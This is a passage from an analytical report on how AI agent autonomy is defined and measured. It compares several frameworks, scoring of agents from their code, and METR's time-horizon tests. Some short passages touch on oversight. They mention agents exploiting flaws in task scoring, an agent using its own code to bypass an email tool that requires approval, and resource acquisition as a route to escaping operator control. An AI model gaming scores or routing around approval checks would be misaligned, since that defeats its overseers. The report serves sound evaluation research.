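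In this scheme, error recovery belongs mostly to adaptability, and task length is one of several things that make an environment complex. The environmental complexity score therefore can't distinguish an agent that works for a long time from one that uses many tools. Shavit and colleagues also say that agenticness is distinct from generality, but they count the range of an agent's goals towards goal complexity. In their example, a system that answers questions about both programming and law has higher goal complexity than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects, and part of the difference between them is breadth.

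In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) drew a similar list from philosophical theories. Dung profiles an AI system by five properties: goal-directedness, autonomy, and the abilities to affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. Three of these closely match properties in Chan and colleagues' list. Dung argues that such a profile is more informative than the alternatives because it allows finer comparisons between systems.

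Later writers often build on earlier ones, so agreement among these lists is limited evidence that they have found the real parts of autonomy. The number of parts also varies. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on an AI safety forum, lists eight dimensions, including adaptation and influence. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, suggests that researchers should treat agency as several dimensions that can each be more or less developed, instead of seeking a canonical definition.

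### Profiles of four AI systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, went furthest in scoring agents on separate dimensions. They graded agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (affecting the environment), goal complexity and generality, and applied the scales to four systems as a demonstration.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
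|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Three of the six pairs of systems have a clear order. Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT and AlphaGo on every dimension, and Waymo's car scores higher than AlphaGo on all four. Ranking the other three pairs would require weighting the dimensions. For example, the car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality. The proportion of clear pairs is weak evidence about agents in general, because it is based on two researchers' judgements about four very different systems. Lassiter and Bent also criticise the generality scale for relying on "mastery" of tasks without defining it.

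Autonomy, one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four separate dimensions, is itself a scale, which they adapted from SAE's levels for cars. At level 1 the system does a single task by itself, and at level 2 it does a range of tasks. At level 3 it does most tasks but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At level 4 it does all tasks in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it does all tasks without oversight. The number of tasks and the freedom from oversight rise together on this scale, so a specialised agent that does one task without oversight is at level 1 by its number of tasks but level 5 by its freedom from oversight.

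Efficacy also combines two factors, how much influence the agent has and whether its environment is simulated, mediated by people or physical. Except for agents that only observe, each step up on either factor adds a point. An agent with limited influence on physical objects therefore scores 3, the same as an agent with intermediate influence that acts through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need adjusting for different uses.

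A more practical problem is that some agents that act online fit neither the mediated nor the physical category. In a mediated environment, people have to carry out anything that affects the real world, and a physical environment consists of tangible objects. An agent that transfers money through a bank's software affects the real world without a person carrying out the transfer, but it doesn't act on tangible objects.

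### Long runs as an axis or an outcome

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) places agents on two axes, autonomy and horizon. Autonomy is the share of decisions the agent takes without a person. Horizon is how long the agent must run to reach its goal, measured in actions, hours or tokens (the units of text a model processes). Horizon is therefore closer to the agent's run time than to the time a person would take to do the task.

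As a run gets longer, it accumulates more text than the model can take in at once, then outlasts a single software process, the interval between a person's visits and the time before some component fails. A person watching closely can deal with each of these problems, but for a highly autonomous agent the scaffold has to. Long autonomous runs therefore require resilience, the ability to continue after a failure, and Nijkamp and colleagues do not make it a third axis.

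Nijkamp and colleagues tested their design at the software company Salesforce by having an agent reproduce a published machine learning result over ten days, with a person attending once a day. The agent's working context was reset 47 times, and each time it resumed from files it had kept. It referred 25 matters to the person, but how autonomous that makes it depends on what counts as a decision. The lead agent woke to take stock and act 211 times, or about eight times for each referral. It also delegated work in 438 sessions, or about 18 for each referral. The researchers describe the campaign as proof that such an agent can exist, not as a benchmark.

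Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents*, treat the ability to keep going differently. They reviewed research on agents that work by typing commands to a computer, and divided these agents' competence into seven abilities:

- issuing commands
- interpreting the results
- managing the software environment
- keeping track of the state of the work
- verifying progress
- recovering from failures
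- controlling side effects

Persistence over a long task is not one of the seven, because it combines keeping track, verifying and recovering. Bin and colleagues call the seven "analytically separable but operationally interdependent". For instance, one can define recovery without mentioning verification, but an agent cannot repair an error it has not noticed.

### Turning several scores into one level

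Some scales use several scores to assign a single level. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) assesses research agents in areas such as reasoning, forming hypotheses and running experiments, and gives each agent the lowest level it reaches in any of them. An agent at level 3 for experiments and level 2 for reasoning and hypotheses is at level 2 overall. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets several conditions for each level. The conditions for level 1 include a score of at least 0.5 for autonomy on bounded tasks and reasonable success with at least three tools.

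Taking the lowest score avoids the need for weights. It makes sense when one weakness prevents a system from using its other abilities, as with the ALFUS group's example of a vehicle that perceives its surroundings too badly to use its tactics. But it hides strengths. Agent A, the coding agent with scores of 9, 2, 1 and 4, would get a 1, and agent B, with 3, 6, 7 and 6, would get a 3. If A's score for task length fell from 9 to 2, its overall level would stay the same. The rule also requires a 3 on one component to be comparable with a 3 on another. It can be badly misleading for judging danger, since an agent that was poor at everything except acquiring resources would get a low level.

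Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, propose keeping the measurements separate and defining categories from them for particular decisions. Their dimensions are decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without intervention) and accountability (who answers for the result). They compare this to lending, where a bank scores borrowers on a continuous scale and moves the cutoff for a loan when the economy changes. A regulator could similarly tighten a rule without redefining what it measured. They accept that decisions require categories and warn that moving thresholds too often would create uncertainty.

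They also point to body mass index, which combines height and weight using an agreed formula and has thresholds of 25 for overweight and 30 for obese. No such formula exists for combining an AI agent's authority and autonomy.

### What the frameworks include

The table below compares nine frameworks by the four candidate components and three other features. "Partly" means that a framework covers an item only as part of another component, at some levels, or as a result of other abilities.

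| Framework | Task length | Goal initiation | Resource acquisition | Error recovery | Human involvement | Generality | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soder and colleagues | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Chan and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
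| Shavit and colleagues | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Dung | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nijkamp and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Bin and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

Human involvement is the only feature that all nine frameworks cover at least in part. Only one framework fully covers task length, only one fully covers error recovery, and none fully covers goal initiation.

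These frameworks almost entirely omit resource acquisition. Soder and colleagues consider the access an agent already has, and the agents that Feng and colleagues describe ask their users for missing passwords, but neither framework grades an agent's ability to obtain more access. Bin and colleagues come closest. They score an agent's ability to control side effects, which includes keeping to resource limits and to restrictions on gaining extra privileges. An agent that gained extra access without permission would therefore score lower, even if doing so took considerable skill.

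This gap may exist because many of these frameworks concern products whose operators provide the computing power, accounts and money. A framework for judging whether an agent could escape its operator's control would need to include resource acquisition.

### One coding agent under four frameworks

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a company's payment software to a new version of a library and fix whatever breaks. The agent works overnight in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software that it can change without affecting customers. It plans the work, runs tests and fixes the errors it finds. Before merging its changes into the company's main code, it stops and asks the developer for approval. The published definitions classify this agent as follows:

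| Framework | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 of 5 | The user only has to approve the merge |
| Soder and colleagues | Level 3 or 4 of 5 | The agent decides how to work, but the user starts it, the sandbox confines it and the merge needs approval |
| Chan and colleagues | High on three properties, low on directness of impact | Nothing reaches the company's software without a person |
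| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 3, efficacy 2, goal complexity 4, generality 2 | It needs a person for the critical decision, works in a simulated environment, handles many subgoals and only writes software |

The agent is on the second-highest level of Feng and colleagues' scale but scores low on the property that Chan and colleagues consider closest to autonomy. Both results follow from the approval step, which involves the user only once in a whole night but prevents the agent from affecting the company's software directly.

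The level also depends on the period assessed. An evaluator who considered only the night's work in the sandbox could put the agent at level 5, because nobody guides it during those hours. Feng and colleagues list closed environments among the settings that might justify level 5. If the evaluator includes the merge, the agent is back at level 4. For Soder and colleagues, the choice between levels 3 and 4 could affect who is liable for a faulty payment.

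If the developer removes the approval step, the agent moves to level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale and its directness of impact rises sharply, although the model is the same. If the developer instead keeps the approval step and swaps in a weaker model that can only make simple repairs, the agent's goal complexity falls, but it remains at level 4. These changes show that the frameworks treat permission and capability as separate concepts, and that a developer could change one without the other.

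### Is autonomy a property of the model or the deployment?

Since one approval step can change the overnight agent's level, Feng and colleagues assign levels to an agent with particular tools in a particular environment. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues also object that scoring an agent from its code misses how it interacts with its user. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), written for software engineers, proposes choosing a level for each task, together with the checks that justify it.

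Even ability depends partly on what surrounds the model. Bin and colleagues cite WildClawBench, a benchmark on which the choice of scaffold changed scores by 18 points.

The case for assessing capability is that permissions are easy to change. Shavit and colleagues define agenticness by what a system can achieve with limited supervision. This definition suits a company about to release a model, which cannot know what permissions each customer will grant. An example from Feng and colleagues also supports assessing capability. An agent that earns money entirely by itself poses similar risks to one that needs only a user's simple approval to do so, even though the first may seem more dangerous.

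A system's autonomy in practice can also differ from what it is formally permitted. Engin and Hand describe medical software that officially only advises doctors. If the doctors hardly ever override its recommendations, the software in effect makes the decision, and its exercised autonomy is higher than its official role suggests. Neither an assessment of the model nor an assessment of the rules for using it would reveal this.

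### Does impact belong in autonomy?

Chan and colleagues include impact because they want to anticipate harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further, claiming that something unable to influence its environment is not an agent. They contrast a financial program that only recommends trades with one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars.

Feng and colleagues use "agency" for the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends on an agent's tools, and "autonomy" for freedom from user involvement. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness doesn't depend on having a physical body, and that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots, though they accept that physical consequences raise the stakes.

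Impact is better measured separately from autonomy. If the two were combined, connecting an agent to the gates of a dam would raise its autonomy score even if it made no more decisions by itself than before. The connection would make the agent more dangerous, and a risk assessment should count that. But with separate scores, the assessor could tell whether the agent needed closer supervision or less powerful tools.

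### Does goal initiation belong in autonomy?

Most of these frameworks assume that people provide the goals. Shavit and colleagues contrast the systems they have in mind with "fully-autonomous systems that set their own goals". For Feng and colleagues, a user always makes the initial request, though the user may be another AI. For Nijkamp and colleagues, a person sets the goal and the agent then decides when and how to act. This assumption suits commercial agents, since a company usually wants its own work done.

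Other researchers treat self-chosen goals as central to autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a 1997 definition by Franklin and Graesser in which an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda". Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades "volition" from 0, for a system that acts only when prompted, to 4, for one that sustains self-directed activity across different situations. The overnight coding agent would have little autonomy under a definition like Franklin and Graesser's, however long it worked, because the developer chose its goal.

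Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include goal initiation only in the highest grade of goal complexity, which also requires everything in the grades below. The scale therefore has no place for a simple program that sets itself small jobs, such as renaming files nobody asked it to touch, but could not manage a complex goal. The overnight agent, by contrast, handles a complex goal that someone else chose. Choosing goals and handling complex ones are different abilities, and the scale would be more informative if it graded them separately.

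### Is task length a component or a result?

Nijkamp and colleagues give run length its own axis because long runs create difficulties that short ones avoid. Bin and colleagues leave it off their list because other abilities explain it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nijkamp and colleagues treat horizon as a requirement of the job, while Bin and colleagues treat persistence as something an agent achieves. A job can require a ten-day run whether or not any agent can last that long. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using length as a rough measure of how complex a goal an agent can pursue, by comparing its tasks with the effort people need for similar ones.

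If Bin and colleagues are right, a profile with separate scores for task length and error recovery counts recovery twice. An agent that got better at repairing its mistakes would improve on both scores, as in the earlier calculation about slips. A buyer might still want both numbers, one to predict whether the agent will finish a job and the other to understand why it fails, but they would not be independent evidence of autonomy.

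In the ten-day campaign, a change to the scaffold removed an obstacle to long unattended work without any change to the model. A subordinate agent that was supposed to watch a running job stopped before the job had finished, which could leave a computer idle. The lead agent added a rule against this to every set of instructions, but the problem happened again. The scaffold was then changed so that a subordinate could not stop while its job was still running, and the problem did not recur. This is a single anecdote, and neither Nijkamp and colleagues nor Bin and colleagues tested how much task length changes when recovery improves and everything else stays the same.

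## Scoring autonomy from code and documentation

An approval step or a sandbox is usually a few lines of code in an agent's scaffold, so an evaluator can find it by reading the code instead of running it. Cihon and colleagues used this idea to build a scoring method for "decision autonomy", a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. The scores mostly measure permitted autonomy, however, because the code shows what the developer lets an agent do.

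### Five attributes and the settings behind them

The method was piloted on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, which often work in groups and send messages to one another. It gives each of five attributes one of three grades. Two attributes concern impact: the actions the agents can take and the environment they work in. The other three concern oversight: how the software arranges the agents' exchanges (orchestration), how often the agents consult a person, and how easily people can see what they are doing (observability).

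| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Where the evaluator looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Any code the agent writes | Code execution setting |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer | Container and browser settings |
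| Orchestration | Fixed in advance | Flexible but finite | No set end | Maximum number of rounds or automatic replies |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | Human input setting |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | Display and logging functions |

A container is an isolated environment where software can run without changing the rest of the computer. Some grades depend on what the developer left out. For example, an application gets the higher grade for actions unless its code explicitly disables code execution.

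### Scoring one application

GraphRAG_Ollama, one of the applications that Cihon and colleagues scored, answers questions about a collection of documents. Its developer tried it on the manual for an engineering program and a data sheet about carbon fibre. A "retriever" agent searches the documents, and a "user proxy" agent relays messages between the retriever and the user. The developer's guide, which includes the main source code, is on ATYUN, a Chinese-language AI site, though Cihon and colleagues may have scored a slightly different version.

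For actions, the code disables code execution and gives the retriever a single function, which searches the documents. The retriever's instructions tell it to execute only that function. This matches the middle grade, which the paper also gives.

The environment is harder to score. The rule for the lower grade requires the container setting to be on and the browser setting to be absent, but the code in the guide contains neither setting. Cihon and colleagues gave the lower grade, which an evaluator working from this code could only infer from AutoGen's default use of a container or from the ban on running code.

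For orchestration, two settings suggest different grades. The retriever's limit of one automatic reply in a row suggests the lower grade, while the conversation's limit of ten rounds suggests the middle one. The published grade is the lower one, and the written definition supports it because the code makes the two agents take turns in a fixed order.

The user proxy always asks the user for input and the retriever never does. The scoring rules for human involvement put such a mixture in the middle, but the published grade is lower. That is reasonable, since every reply from the retriever goes back to the user proxy, which then asks the user for input. However, the paper gives the higher grade to another application, Dream Team, which it describes as having the same mixture.

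The published grade for observability is middle. The user sees the search results in a chat window, but the developer chose not to show the retriever's own messages there because passing the results through them spoiled the formatting.

The five grades in the finished profile are middle, lower, lower, lower and middle. The developer used a small version of the Llama 3 model and suggested a larger one for anyone with the hardware to run it. A larger model might answer much harder questions, but the grades would stay the same.

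### Ten applications compared

Three researchers scored ten applications and agreed on a grade for each attribute. They also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
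| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The paper's text mistakenly says that no application received the lower grade for observability, but its results table gives that grade to five applications and the higher grade to none.

Kappa across all the attributes was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement, but agreement was poor for actions. They attribute the poor agreement to developers who add their own tools or a second framework, so that the AutoGen settings no longer describe everything the agents can do. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly every case belongs in the same category, as here.

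The grades do not put the applications in a single order. For example, GPT-Academic sets no end point for its agents' exchanges but consults the user at every step, while Composio fixes the exchanges in advance but never consults the user. In 25 of the 45 possible pairs, each application has a higher grade than the other on at least one attribute, so ranking them would require weighting the attributes. Without observability, which the raters found hard to score, the number of such pairs falls to 11. Developers can set these attributes separately, but ten applications are too few to show how often they do.

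Most of the developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, but Composio consistently ran code outside the protected container. Shared defaults could make attributes correlate across applications even though a developer could change each one independently.

### Grading products from their documentation

Outsiders can rarely inspect the code of commercial agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products as of the end of 2025, 23 of them fully closed source. The researchers relied on public documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and invited the companies to correct the drafts. They ran no experiments, and even for open-source products they read the documentation instead of the code.

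They chose the 30 from 95 candidates. A product had to be publicly available, suited to general-purpose tasks and at least moderately autonomous, so the sample cannot show how autonomous AI products are in general. For each of the 30, they filled in 45 fields covering the product, the company behind it, technical design, autonomy and control, interaction with websites and other software, and safety. The fields on autonomy and control cover the product's level of autonomy, which actions need approval, what users can see during a run, how they can stop it and how they can monitor the product's use.

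The level comes from Feng and colleagues' five-level scale of user involvement, and it differed between kinds of product.

| Kind of product | Number | Usual levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | ChatGPT Agent, 2 to 4 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Perplexity's Comet, 4 to 5 |
| Business platforms, while the customer designs an agent | 13 | 1 to 2 | HubSpot's Breeze, 1 to 3 |
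| The same platforms, once the agent is in use | 13 | 3 to 5 | HubSpot's Breeze, 5 |

The usual levels fit the examples only loosely. Claude Code, which the Index counts as a chat application, ranges from level 1 in its planning mode to level 4 when the user turns on automatic approval. That range is wider than the gap between most kinds of product, so a level describes one mode of a product better than it describes the whole product.

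An agent can also score high because it lacks a user control. Comet scores 4 to 5 because, once a user has sent a request, it continues without further approval and the user cannot easily intervene until it finishes.

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were much more common in the safety fields, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. Business platforms lacked 66% of the safety information, browser agents 60% and chat applications 44%. According to the website of *The AI Agent Index*, only 4 of the 13 products with "frontier levels of autonomy" disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

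An empty entry means the researchers found no public information about a feature, which may still exist. For example, four products that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them, but their makers may have built one. Only four companies sent substantive comments on the drafts, so most entries depend on what the companies chose to publish.

### Permissions depend on the route and the mode

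In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) inspected the code, settings, tests and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects. In 148 of them, an agent could run commands on a computer. Of these 148, 137 had some control that required approval or authorisation, and 103 had a sandbox or similar isolation.

These controls may cover only some of the ways to perform an action. An agent that needs approval to delete a file through one tool might delete it through another without asking. Dai and colleagues identified 123 projects in which the software checks an action in interactive use but might allow it without that check in another mode, such as an automatic one. They present these as situations to review, not confirmed faults. In 127 projects, extensions could add tools after an evaluator had read the code, widening what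 the agent could do.

One setting can also move two attributes in opposite directions. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that restricts which files and networks its commands can reach, and Anthropic says turning it on reduces permission requests. By Cihon and colleagues' attributes, the sandbox makes the agent less autonomous in its environment but more autonomous in its dealings with the user, because it consults them less often.

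### Little evidence about the four components

Inspection reveals much less about task length, error recovery, goal initiation and resource acquisition. A limit of ten rounds restricts how long an agent can run, but a strong model might finish a day's skilled work within that limit, while a weak one might achieve nothing. Code that retries a failed step shows that the developer planned for errors, but not whether the model will notice them.

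For resource acquisition, an evaluator can check whether an agent has a payment tool or internet access, but not whether it would manage to open an account and rent a server. Cihon and colleagues left goals out of their scores because goals depend partly on the model and on how people use the agent. They suggested that future work could rate goal setting, but thought this might need measures besides code inspection.

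*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limit with a program containing two agents. The first can search the web and hand work to the second, which can send email if a person approves. The paper's software finds both agents, the handover and the approval requirement, but it cannot determine whether the first agent will search or hand over work, or whether the second will try to send email.

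### Cheaper and safer, but for a narrower question

Cihon and colleagues claim that inspection is cheaper and safer than testing a running agent. They are right that the evaluation itself is safer, since an agent that nobody runs cannot damage anything, but a reassuring grade could still lead someone to deploy a dangerous agent.

The claim about cost is plausible, but the pilot gives no figures for time or money, and it needed three researchers to score ten applications. Automation makes the claim more plausible, since Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 agent programs, far more than researchers could read by hand. In a sample of 60 programs, AgentFlow analysed all but one and found 738 agents and 60 control policies, such as approval requirements. An older tool found only 284 agents and no control policies in the same sample, so an automated score can depend heavily on which tool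 produced it.

Some questions about permissions still require running the agent. For example, a project's instruction file shows which permissions it requests, but not whether a coding agent needs them for a task. *Aletheia* (2026) tests this by having the agent do the task with all the requested permissions, then again with one removed.

Cihon and colleagues proposed comparing their grades with tests of running agents, but did not do so in the pilot. Until someone does, the grades are most useful for screening. An evaluator could use them to decide which agents to test and how secure the test environment should be.

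### When the model decides the workflow

The developer's code decides which agent acts next in GraphRAG_Ollama, whereas in a general coding agent the model chooses each step and can often write and run arbitrary code. Nearly all such agents would get the higher grade for actions, as eight of the ten AutoGen applications already did, and the orchestration grade would add little information beyond any limit on the number of steps. Wang and colleagues restrict AgentFlow to programs built on agent frameworks and exclude products such as Claude Code.

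The rules have also moved out of ordinary code. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that organisations typically write their policies for coding agents in plain-language files, which the scaffold gives to the model along with the task. An evaluator can read a rule such as "ask before deleting anything", but has to run the agent to find out whether the model follows it.

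Inspection still works for limits that the software enforces. A sandbox with no internet connection stops an agent from sending email whatever the model outputs, and a limit of 20 steps ends the run at the twentieth. But the evaluator has to check every way the agent could take an action. If an agent can run its own code and has internet access and the password to a mail account, it can write a script that sends email without using the email tool that requires approval.

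## Tests of how long a task an agent can complete

An agent's code shows what it is allowed to do, but evaluators have to give it a day's skilled work to learn whether it can finish it. The best-known test of this kind measures an agent's time horizon, usually the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps.

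The time-horizon graph soon became one of the most widely shared charts in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who post it often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That claim is much broader than one about agents' performance on a set of software tasks.

### Tasks, people and repeated runs

The measurement starts with a suite of tasks. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. An agent might have to write a function or train a program to classify data. Each task has written instructions and a scoring program that checks whether the result passes.

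METR measures how long the tasks take people by hiring professionals with an average of about five years' experience. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The human task time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no usable times, an expert estimates the figure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, reports that 29% of the task times were estimated this way.

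METR's staff then run the agent on every task, usually six or eight times, and record each run as a success or a failure. They also look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and change the score where necessary.

Finally, they fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to human task time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

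Here *t* is the human task time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is one half. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the agent's results most probable. Similar tasks belong to a family, and each task's weight is divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so four variations on one problem together count as much as two unrelated problems.

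To estimate the margin of error, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve to each sample. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

### A worked example with GPT-5

In August 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve relating task length to GPT-5's chance of success.

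An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so at 25 minutes *b*(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the two base-2 logarithms is 2.454, so *b* is 1.386/2.454, or about 0.565. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.565), or about 0.57.

An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than the horizon. Multiplying 1.81 by 0.565 gives 1.02, and 1 / (1 + exp(1.02)) is about 0.26. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

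| Human task time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The curve falls slowly, so the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. For 99% reliability, the formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

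The predicted 50% is an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If runs were independent and depended only on task length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Whether an agent can do a task therefore depends in large part on something other than its length.

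### What the tasks leave out

The time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, not how long it can act alone. METR's tasks are also unusual because the people it times know nothing about them beforehand, so METR compares these people to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who already knew the software might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

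METR's tasks are also less messy than most jobs. They rarely require working with other people, and software can check the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. For example, code may pass every test but be too badly organised to maintain.

An agent's time horizon also depends on the field. METR compared several fields and found similar exponential growth in horizons but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so "this agent has a two-hour horizon" is incomplete without a qualifier such as "on software tasks like METR's".

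### Results up to May 2026

METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, some of them because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. It also increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new suite changed several earlier estimates.

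| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval on the new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% with the new tasks, although the model had not changed. Because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

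At the same time, METR replaced the software it uses to run the tests, which let it see how much the scaffold matters. On the original tasks, switching to the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. Most differences were small compared with the margins of error, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

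The new suite also soon had too few hard tasks to measure newer agents precisely. In February 2026 METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains why the interval is so wide in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The model consistently failed so few tasks that the data could hardly distinguish a horizon of 10 hours from one of 50.

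In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That amounts to a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original seven-month doubling time.

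This progress is faster than most people at METR would have guessed a year earlier, if Cotra is typical. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a task length of 24 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra expected more than 100 hours.

Such long horizons are based on human completion times that are hard to check. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. Paying several professionals to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail.

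METR also gave the models tasks that require judgement, because progress on work that a computer can check may not carry over to work that it can't. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct results, which is much easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and by this account METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

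These results are evidence against treating the horizon as a general limit on the length of work an agent can do. Models that can finish week-long software tasks graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, though grading one takes a person far less than a week. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides similar evidence. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

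*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's results with internal data from AI companies. It reports that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Part of that gap could come from the extrapolation, which uses a separate index of AI capability, and part from the difference between METR's tasks and the companies' work.

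### Does human time track difficulty?

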